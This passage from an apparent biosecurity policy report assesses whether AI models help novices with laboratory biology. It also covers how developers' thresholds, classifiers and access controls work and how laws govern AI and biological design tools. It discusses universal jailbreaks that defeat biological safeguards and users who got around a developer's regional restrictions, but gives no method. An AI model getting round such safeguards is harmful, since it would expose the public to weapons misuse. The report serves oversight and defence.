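AI users did somewhat better on parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions. The researchers also divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

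Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so it does not show whether they would have got past a DNA supplier's checks. They also did the tasks separately, not as one continuous project. The funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but according to Hong and colleagues the representatives had no authority over the trial's design.

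### Why the result fits both no effect and a real one

The main comparison depends on the nine people who finished. If two more members of the AI group had finished, their success rate would have been 7.8 per cent and AI would have appeared to help. With numbers this small, chance can easily hide a real effect or create a false one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

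The researchers had expected many more successes, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial like theirs would have detected this only about 36 per cent of the time. A statistically non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

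The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which also allowed for differences in people's ability. In this model, AI multiplies a novice's chance of success in a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and its lower end would mean that AI users succeed about a quarter less often. However, the estimated probability that AI helps is about 85 per cent.

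The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the measure they had announced beforehand. It also averages over very different tasks. Its upper limit may be the most useful result, since it makes it unlikely that the models of that summer would give typical novices a large gain, such as a fivefold one.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes "a positive trend". That is fair for the intermediate steps, but the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure.

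The low success rates surprised most specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the results from 77 people. The median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 per cent. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but people who have practised a skill for years may well forget how hard it was to learn.

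### High scores on computer tasks

AI models do far better in written tests than one would expect from the laboratory trial. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article by one of the trial's senior researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

In newer tests, models carry out tasks on a computer instead of answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes tasks that require both biology and programming, on which the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a test in a real laboratory, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. This shows that a model can sometimes do without a human's manual skill, but one successful run doesn't show how reliable such a system is.

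Scores also depend heavily on how realistic the questions are. *LABBench2* (2026) replaced an earlier biology test with harder versions of its tasks, in which models had to write their own answers and find information in files or other sources. Accuracy was between 26 and 46 per cent lower, depending on the model. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether models could operate biological design tools. Many models scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but every model did worse when the question described a realistic project. Some models could run the tools, but not consistently.

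These tests have no human users, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and had up to 13 hours for some of them. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Unlike the interval from the laboratory trial, this one is well above 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

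The ratio makes the two trials look further apart than they are. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts accuracy in the computer trial at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so novices got most answers wrong even with AI. If those rounded figures are right, the gain was about 12 percentage points, close to the 13.5-point lead AI users had in the cell-growing task. The computer trial's ratio is much higher mainly because novices without AI got almost everything wrong.

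AI clearly helped in the computer trial but made no detectable difference to the core laboratory sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital work than for physical work. This is the simplest explanation for the trials' different results, but the trials also used different people, tasks and measures of success.

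### Why novices gained so little in the laboratory

One explanation is that novices cannot get the information a model can provide. Specialists write most test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but beginners may not know which details to include. The computer trial supports this, because models alone often did better than novices with the same kind of help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not getting the best out of the models.

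The laboratory participants may also have used AI badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed in the cell-growing task. This is only weak evidence against the idea that novices needed to use AI more, because those who were struggling may have asked the most questions.

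Other skills are hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while people without AI increasingly believed it would have helped them.

The models also gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined conversations and notebooks from the trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. They found that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked for the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the physical work. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as requesting the correct materials and only 12 as succeeding, which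 made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and went on to use those.

This raises the success rate for the physical part of the task from 12 out of 56 (21 per cent) to 12 out of 29 (41 per cent). If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been the most capable in the laboratory.

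Rodriguez and colleagues make a good case that bad advice explains part of the failure. Their figures show that practical skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. Developers can correct wrong advice by releasing a better model, but it is less clear how much a better model would help someone with poor technique.

### How long a result from 2025 stays valid

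The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Developers released four new leading models during the trial, according to METR, and have since replaced all of those models with more capable ones. Rodriguez and colleagues write that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better.

Findings about language models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 published experiments on newer models. By September 2026, 44 per cent of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34 per cent had weakened. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures that newer models had overcome. This is a good reason not to quote the 5.2 per cent figure as if it described AI today. It does not show that the laboratory result is out of date, because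 that result also depends on people, who do not improve at the same rate as models.

As of December 2026, no research group appears to have published a later randomised laboratory trial. A METR article on why such trials are slow reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and that four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. It proposes running a trial about every six months, with several models in each, and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money.

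Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the results and asked them about a repeat of the trial. The median prediction for the AI group was a success rate of 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts offer little reassurance, because the same people had just been wrong about the first trial and their new estimates may be too close to the one result they had seen.

### How much weight to give difficulty in an audit

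Technical difficulty may always have been a weaker control than it seemed. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, which many thousands of students learn every year.

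The laboratory trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the novices with internet access but no AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But combining several skills was much harder, and 93 per cent of this group did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks. An attacker would not have that deadline, and more of the novices might have finished with more time.

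A high failure rate also offers less protection when many people try. Among ten randomly chosen members of the internet group, there was about an even chance that at least one had completed the core sequence. Completing it is still far from making a weapon, because the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials.

An audit should therefore weight difficulty according to the person and the kind of work. The weights below are judgements based on the evidence above.

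| Person and work | Effect of AI on difficulty | Evidence | Weight as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice working on a computer | Weakened | Tested | Low |
| Novice doing laboratory work by hand | No clear change with models from mid-2025 | Tested in one large trial | Moderate, until a newer trial |
| Novice who hires a laboratory | Partly bypassed | Argued | Low, so the laboratory's checks on clients matter more |
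| Trained biologist writing a plan | Weakened | Tested, partly by AI companies | Low, even without AI |
| Trained biologist doing laboratory work | Unknown | No large trial | Low, even without AI |

The gap in the last row is serious, because trained people have less to learn and are better able to spot a model's mistakes. METR warns that trials with experts will be much harder to run. There are fewer experts to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new. An auditor should record "unknown" here rather than "unchanged", since nobody has shown that AI makes no difference to experts.

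Nobody is responsible for maintaining scientific difficulty as a barrier, either. An export office can revise a control list that has stopped working, but nobody can make biology harder without also hindering the training of doctors and vaccine researchers. In any row where AI weakens this barrier, only those who run other controls, such as DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and AI developers, can act. The audit should check that those controls would still work against someone who no longer finds the science hard.

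Governments could also decide in advance what result would make them lower the weight for novices. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points in a future trial as an example of a larger effect that would matter for policy. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat trial found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. These estimates are guesses about a rare event, but they suggest that specialists would treat such a result as a reason to strengthen other controls. The entry for novices in the laboratory also needs an expiry date, because without a new trial no result would trigger a change.

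## AI developers, biological design tools and the rules that bind them

The difficulty of biology is a safeguard that nobody maintains, but an AI company can decide who uses its models and for what. OpenAI or Anthropic can test a model before release, refuse dangerous requests and close a user's account, because the model runs on computers that the company controls. Universities release many biological design tools as files that anyone can download, and the developers then have little control over how the tools are used.

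### What the developer of a chatbot can do

The large developers test a model on tasks related to making weapons before they release it. They compare the results with thresholds, which are levels of ability that each company has described in advance in its own policy. A model that may have reached a threshold gets extra safeguards. The company trains it to refuse certain requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Staff can then ban a user or contact the police. Vaccine researchers ask many of the questions that classifiers are designed to detect, so a company may also give vetted scientists wider access. The company publishes its findings in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

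OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas the company tracks. A model reaches the "High" level in this area if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI applied this level to a product for the first time, ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company chose the label as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give novices such help. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) therefore goes too far in taking the label to mean that it can. An auditor should record the label as a decision about safeguards, not as a test result.

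The label soon stopped being unusual. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives the same reasoning for that model's "thinking" version, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant* card extends the label to the Instant line. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside commentary, notes that OpenAI used to argue that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but that from ChatGPT agent onwards its argument has depended on the safeguards working.

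A safeguard that catches only some requests can still be useful if its mistakes are independent. Suppose someone needs 20 dangerous answers, asks each question once, and faces a filter that misses half of them at random. The chance of getting all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any question, removes this protection because the filter then fails on all 20 together. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for such jailbreaks of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. This is a good way to find flaws, but outsiders learn little about the filters unless the company publishes the results.

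The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that independently evaluates advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts needed several hours to find them in newer models, up from minutes in earlier ones. The safeguards probably stop many casual users, but an auditor should not rely on them to stop a patient and skilled team.

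### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic took a similar precaution in 2025, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model provided a level of help that called for them (*System card*, 2025). By 2026 it was using two levels written specifically for chemical and biological weapons.

CB-1 concerns weapons that somebody has made before. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the company's policy. CB-2 concerns new weapons and much more expert users. The company's published verdicts in 2026 include these:

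| Model | Anthropic's own judgement |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2, "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as CB-1, with the same protections as Opus 5 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Mythos 5, says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless placed the model below CB-2.

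That verdict depends on the company's wording of the threshold, which it had recently changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* tracks the change through Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May. The older version concerned helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the newer one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems like a higher bar, because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best member. The company would probably have found it harder to place Mythos 5 below the older threshold. A threshold that a company can edit is still better than none, provided the auditor records the wording along with the verdict.

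Anthropic made these judgements itself. The Mythos 5 card cites outside testing by METR, but that testing concerned a different conclusion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for a later verdict that a model had not reached CB-2. The reviewers noted how much the assessment relied on tests that need many hours of human work, and they knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Outsiders with only the published card can check the company's reasoning but cannot repeat its tests. The evidence grade for all these models should be "tested, by the developer".

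There is also some evidence from real use. The Congressional Research Service notes that the five cases of suspected weapons-related work Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved people who had got around its safeguards, including those meant to keep out users in certain regions. The cases show that the company's monitoring can catch users its refusals fail to stop, but not how many others the monitoring missed.

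### What design tools can and cannot do

In March 2025 a committee assessed biological design tools in the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It looked at how much they added to what a malicious person could already do, and reached a different answer for each of three uses:

- Existing tools could design or redesign toxins, but the harm would probably be local.
- They could predict some specific features that make an existing pathogen more harmful, but a shortage of data and the complexity of living systems held them back.
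- None could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

The committee also stressed that a design has no effect until somebody makes and tests it, and that the tools do not necessarily make this physical work easier. Automated laboratories might make it easier.

The committee's finding of "none" for viruses needed revising in less than a year. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a webinar talk for the Asia Centre for Health Security, Zakaria (2026) described an experiment in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made the viruses, which killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and designing a virus that spreads between humans is a much harder problem.

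The committee had expected such changes and recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which developments will prompt a new assessment. For example, if researchers compile good data linking the genes of viruses to the severity of disease, officials check whether new models can predict that severity. New datasets give an early warning because models cannot learn such links until someone has collected the data.

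It is hard to decide when an "if" has come true. One of the committee's triggers is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". The bacteriophage experiment comes close to that description, but a sceptic could argue that one successful project is not "predictable" and that the committee had human disease in mind. The committee wanted the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute to run the strategy. Whoever runs it will need triggers precise enough that two officials reading the same paper would agree on whether one had been met.

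### An index of the tools of most concern

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to identify which tools deserve attention first. They divided the field into eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments, and found 1,131 tools. They selected 57 of the most advanced and scored each on the capabilities that would matter for misuse and on its maturity and availability. They combined these scores to place each tool in one of three groups.

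RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be examined case by case. The researchers saw no need for immediate action on the remaining 29. According to Zakaria, more than 60 per cent of the Red tools, or at least eight, are open source.

Thirteen out of 57 is 23 per cent, but the share among all 1,131 tools is probably far lower, because the researchers chose the 57 for being advanced. The scores are expert judgements of what a tool could contribute, and nobody has shown that a malicious user could turn its output into a weapon. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the researchers did not name the tools. Withholding the names is reasonable, since a public list would help malicious users find the most useful tools.

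RAND is building the observatory as a regularly updated version of the index. It plans to publish summaries, share the details only with trusted governments, and offer a calculator developers can use to rate their own tools. RAND says the calculator will not certify that a tool is safe.

Rules written for chatbots fit these tools badly. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* argued this in 2023 on the grounds that design tools need less computing power to train than language models and that their developers often release them openly. A law that applies only to models trained with a lot of computing power will therefore miss most of them. Zakaria adds that the 1,131 tools come from 76 countries, and even the 57 advanced ones come from 24, so no single government could regulate them all.

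Chatbots and design tools are also becoming less separate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) pays particular attention to design tools that AI agents operate. An agent may run a design tool for someone who could not run it alone, although the agents that Lee and colleagues tested did so unreliably. The agent's refusal could then prevent that person from misusing a tool that has no safeguards of its own, but it would not stop an expert who can use the tool directly.

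### Letting some users in

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello (2026) propose controlling who gets access to the riskier tools. They sort tools into four risk levels and distinguish two kinds of access. Users who download the full model can change it, pass it on and remove any safeguards. If they instead send requests to the developer's computers, they get answers without getting the model, and the developer can see what they ask for.

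| Risk level, with an example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low: a broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated experimentally | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium: designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy | Such users, if they also have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
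| 4, high: learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes and new experimental data | Such users, if a specific project requires the tool | Such users, if they also have a reason to use the tool |

At level 2, a developer might check a person's email address and institution. Level 3 adds a phone call or an identity document and some sign that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer would look at project plans or grant papers and perhaps contact a colleague.

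The framework's best idea is that hosting a tool can make it both safer and more widely used. Many biologists cannot run a large model themselves, and a simple web service lets them use one without powerful computers or programming skill. Commercial developers already work this way. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model, through an online service, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

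The user checks are less certain to work. Carter and Butchello adapted them from the checks DNA companies run on customers, but they are less demanding than those the companies are supposed to apply to high-risk orders. The companies did badly in the test with a fictitious buyer that Zakaria and colleagues cited, and a university laboratory with no compliance staff is unlikely to do better.

Costs and scientific norms are also obstacles. Several of the organisations that Carter and Butchello studied had to find money for computing, lawyers or staff. Scientific journals often require authors to release their data and code, so developers who withhold them may struggle to publish. Researchers at new or poor institutions have fewer credentials to show. One interviewee said that some scientists may fear that disclosing their research interests will expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.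 Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms, which is more realistic than asking every laboratory to build its own. Their report had funding from Sentinel Bio.

Withholding the weights may also achieve little if the code and training data are public, because, as Carter and Butchello explain, someone with enough computing power can use them to train an equivalent model. Some researchers therefore want to control certain data as well. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researcher Guerra proposes tiered access that would let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. This could work for data that nobody has collected yet, but most existing biological data is free online, and governments cannot withdraw it now.

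Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that filters on a design tool's requests and outputs cannot work well, because nobody can yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do. They propose checking the users instead, with a three-tier scheme modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. They are right about the most original designs, but a filter can still detect a request that names a known pathogen, so a developer has reason to use both filters and user checks.

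### When anyone can download the model

Publishing a general model's weights removes most of the developer's safeguards at once. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to change its behaviour, and that even well-meaning users may accidentally weaken its safety training. Licences offer little protection. People allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

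| Control | Model on the developer's computers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Can lead to new safeguards or a delay | The last chance to prevent misuse |
| Trained refusals | Apply to every user | Apply until somebody removes them |
| Classifiers | The developer runs and updates them | Each user decides whether to run them |
| Vetting and bans | Possible | Impossible after release |
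| Logs and reports to the police | Possible | The developer sees nothing |
| Withdrawal | Possible | Impossible once people have copies |

In the audit's terms, open weights let a user bypass the developer, however good the safeguards on the developer's other models. An auditor should therefore ask how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the same gap applied to biology, open models would match the ChatGPT agent of July 2025 between December 2025 and May 2027. These dates are only a rough guide, because the estimate is old and not specific to biology, but they suggest that a company's safeguards on any one level of ability gain between a few months and nearly two years before open models catch up. Governments could use that time to improve the checks on DNA orders and laboratories,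 which work the same way whichever model a buyer has used.

There is a serious case for open models because scientists can examine them, reproduce results and adapt them to problems that no company finds profitable. Özcan and colleagues point to the growing number of contributors to open AI projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and to a study's forecast that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. They admit that direct evidence on advanced open AI models is limited.

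Open-weight models could also help with governance itself. The OPCW's working group wants AI systems that run without a connection to outside networks, and Smith and colleagues suggest that governments prepare their BWC reports on their own computers. An open-weight model suits both purposes. The developer of a closed model could license a private copy, but a foreign ministry might not want its confidential declarations to depend on one American company.

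Özcan and colleagues want developers to release model weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable, rather than make a simple choice between open and closed. This principle is right but hard to apply. In mid-2025 they found no common standard for this decision, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. Open release remains the sensible default for most small protein models, and Carter and Butchello recommend it for their lowest risk level.

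### The law at the end of 2026

American federal law leaves most of this to the companies. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had passed no law giving regulators broad authority over AI. Two federal policies from 2026 address related risks but do not extend to AI developers. The July policy on high-risk life sciences research covers plans to make a dangerous agent that was first designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building the models, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" such as certain countries. The November policy on DNA screening imposes duties on suppliers and their customers.

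In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap systematically by examining 14 American and 4 British laws, policies and guidance documents. They found none that required a licence or report, or imposed a restriction, when an AI system produced a protein design. The rules applied only later, when someone ordered DNA or worked with a listed agent. This was a student-style hackathon project without independent legal review, but its main finding is consistent with the Congressional Research Service's account.

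Rules for the developers of the largest general models come from the European Union and a few American states.

| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Does it name chemical and biological risk? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Applies to new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, in the Act's preamble and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office |
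| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, in its definition of catastrophic risk | The state receives incident reports, and its attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, in its definition of the harm it aims to prevent | A state office and the attorney general |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Its reported terms are general | Outside auditors and a committee of each company's board |

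The European rules are the strongest. Developers of the most powerful general models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks that signatories must assess. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. Developers of open-weight models in this class have the same duties, but Özcan and colleagues note that because these models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises precautions beforehand.

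California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Manlangit and colleagues reasonably describe the law as not specific to biosecurity, but it does name expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon as one way a model could cause a catastrophe. The state does not repeat developers' tests. If a company's published account is honest but its tests are poor, the law gives officials little to enforce. The White House accord depends even more on the companies, because nobody can take a signatory to court for breaking it.

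None of these rules is likely to apply to a typical biological design tool. The European duties are for general-purpose models, and a program that only designs proteins probably does not qualify as one. The two state laws concern models trained with enormous computing power. The laws therefore add the most for developers that already had written safeguards and almost nothing for the 13 tools in RAND's top group.

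### Who hears about a suspicious user

A developer that finds a possible weapons project has no general legal duty to tell the OPCW or any BWC body. Under the new laws, developers report European incidents to the AI Office, and Californian ones to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. If an incident in California poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

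These duties mostly cover accidents and harm. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophe and loss of control over a model that results in injury. A user who spends weeks asking about a pathogen does not meet the definition, because no harm has occurred yet. In most cases the company still decides whether to call the police about such a user, and OpenAI and Anthropic have handled these cases differently.

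Arrangements for reporting users to law enforcement are less developed for biological design tools. A few of the people Carter and Butchello consulted suggested linking monitoring of these tools to law enforcement, but the framework does not develop the idea. A university that publishes a tool for download also cannot report its users, because it does not know who they are.

The treaty bodies are not ready to receive such reports either. The BWC's support unit has no power to investigate, and the OPCW could not inspect a chatbot user's laboratory based only on a company's report. A better first recipient for chemical cases is each CWC member's national authority, which knows the country's chemical industry and already deals with the OPCW. The working group's plan to help national authorities recognise signs of AI misuse would be more useful if companies knew whom to contact. The BWC does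 not require an equivalent office, so each government would have to name one for biological cases.

More than 50 specialists discussed the wider problem at a Washington meeting in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that they found responsibility scattered among agencies and companies, and wanted lasting channels for sharing information. Several also suggested publishing general test results while keeping the sensitive details in protected channels. Companies could also use such channels to warn each other about users they have banned, who can currently open accounts with other companies that may not know about the ban.

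A legal duty to report users would need a clear threshold. A reasonable one might require both sustained technical help with a known weapons agent and some sign that the user has no legitimate purpose, with a trained person judging each case. Companies would still miss people, and some scientists would face unwelcome questions. But a narrow duty with a named recipient for the reports would improve on the present arrangement, in which the outcome depends on which company's chatbot the person used.

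Reports about suspected state programmes need a different route. If the military research institute linked to one of the users in Anthropic's September disclosure were part of a weapons programme, telling the institute's own government would only warn the people responsible. Anthropic would have to tell another government, which could compare the report with its own intelligence and raise the matter under Article V of the BWC or ask for an inspection under the CWC. The accused state would then be entitled to ask for the evidence, most of which would be a private company's records of what a customer had typed.

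## Expert judgement, scenarios and exercises

Some questions in an audit cannot be answered from data, such as how governments would respond if someone started an epidemic with an AI-designed virus, or how often such attacks will happen. An auditor who needs an answer has to ask people with relevant knowledge and decide how far to trust them. Their answers count as "argued" on the audit's evidence scale, however many of them agree.

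### Ways of asking experts

An interviewer can press one expert until a vague fear becomes a specific claim, but nobody else is there to challenge it.

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, adds that challenge without a meeting. Each expert answers a set of questions alone and gives reasons. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, revising their views if they wish. The process usually ends after two or three rounds, when the answers stop changing much. Anonymity lets a junior scientist safely disagree with a famous one. Many organisers hope for consensus, but some use a variant called the policy Delphi to find out where people disagree and why.

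In a workshop, experts argue face to face, which is quicker but lets confident people dominate. A tabletop exercise is a workshop in which the organisers reveal a story in stages and the participants explain what they would do at each one. Exercises are useful for discovering that two agencies each expect the other to act, but they don't show how likely the story is, because the organisers wrote it.

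Repeated rounds do not always bring agreement. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes an earlier Delphi study in which researchers asked 59 experts who was most likely to carry out a biological attack, what agent they would use, and whether intelligence agencies could anticipate it. The experts disagreed, and the researchers thought this made it harder to design rules for legitimate research. A government that had consulted only one or two of them would have missed this disagreement.

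### What the interviews and meetings found

The Harvard Sussex researchers interviewed specialists in chemistry, biology, international policy and computer science. According to the University of Sussex, they found that many fears were either general or tied to narrow scenarios, and concluded that much existing regulation "holds promise" for dealing with what people feared. The conclusion on regulation matters more for an audit, but it is hard to use because the published summary does not say how many people were interviewed or which regulations the researchers had in mind.

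Their Delphi study is closer to what an auditor needs. In it, experts assess how well prepared existing mechanisms are for a set of scenarios, what would improve them, and who should make the changes. The team does not appear to have published results as of December 2026. Britain's foreign ministry funds the project and takes part in the treaty meetings, so the results will be more persuasive if the team also publishes the answers of experts who think the existing mechanisms are failing.

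In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 science academies, tried out the kind of scientific advisory body that BWC members were considering. It invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, and another 20 people to observe online (*Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation*, 2024). The participants singled out AI-aided protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty and suggested that a temporary group of specialists study it. They also warned that concern about AI might distract governments from more likely biological threats. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a weapon with AI, but that finding would need updating to reflect the suspected cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

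The organisers judged the trial a success. It showed that scientists from many countries could agree on a joint report in two days, although they attempted no recommendations and none of them had to defend a government's position. The trial could not test whether such a body would need consensus, which states have been arguing about in the real negotiations. In one discussion, participants claimed that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, while in another they claimed it could widen it. The organisers explain that participants in the more hopeful discussion had left out the cost of running the tools.

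A year later, RAND Europe and NTI brought together about 25 experts from government, industry and research alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The experts filled in questionnaires and then met in three sessions. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that they wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with measurable signs of risk, and strongly supported "if-then" thresholds of the kind the US National Academies proposed soon afterwards. They also proposed eight actions, including shared international standards, better measurement of risk, and "coalitions of the willing". Few people would object to any of these actions, but they are not ranked, so they give a government little help in deciding what to fund first.

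NTI held a tabletop exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes its fictional scenario, in which an extremist group with trained scientists poses as a biotechnology company, designs a virus with the help of AI and causes more than 60 million deaths. In the last of three stages, the 14 participants acted as a commission of inquiry and judged six ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools, which produced a rough ranking. They considered how well each would work, whether it was feasible and how much it would hold back science.

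| Measure | The participants' view |
|---|---|
| Managed access to the tools | Moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done properly |
| Incentives, such as conditions on research grants | Supported, especially at national level |
| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high effectiveness, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but doubtful against determined attackers |
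| Punishment, such as prosecution or sanctions | Sharply divided, with some doubting that states could agree on enforcement |
| Controls on training data | Least support, because so much of the data is already public |

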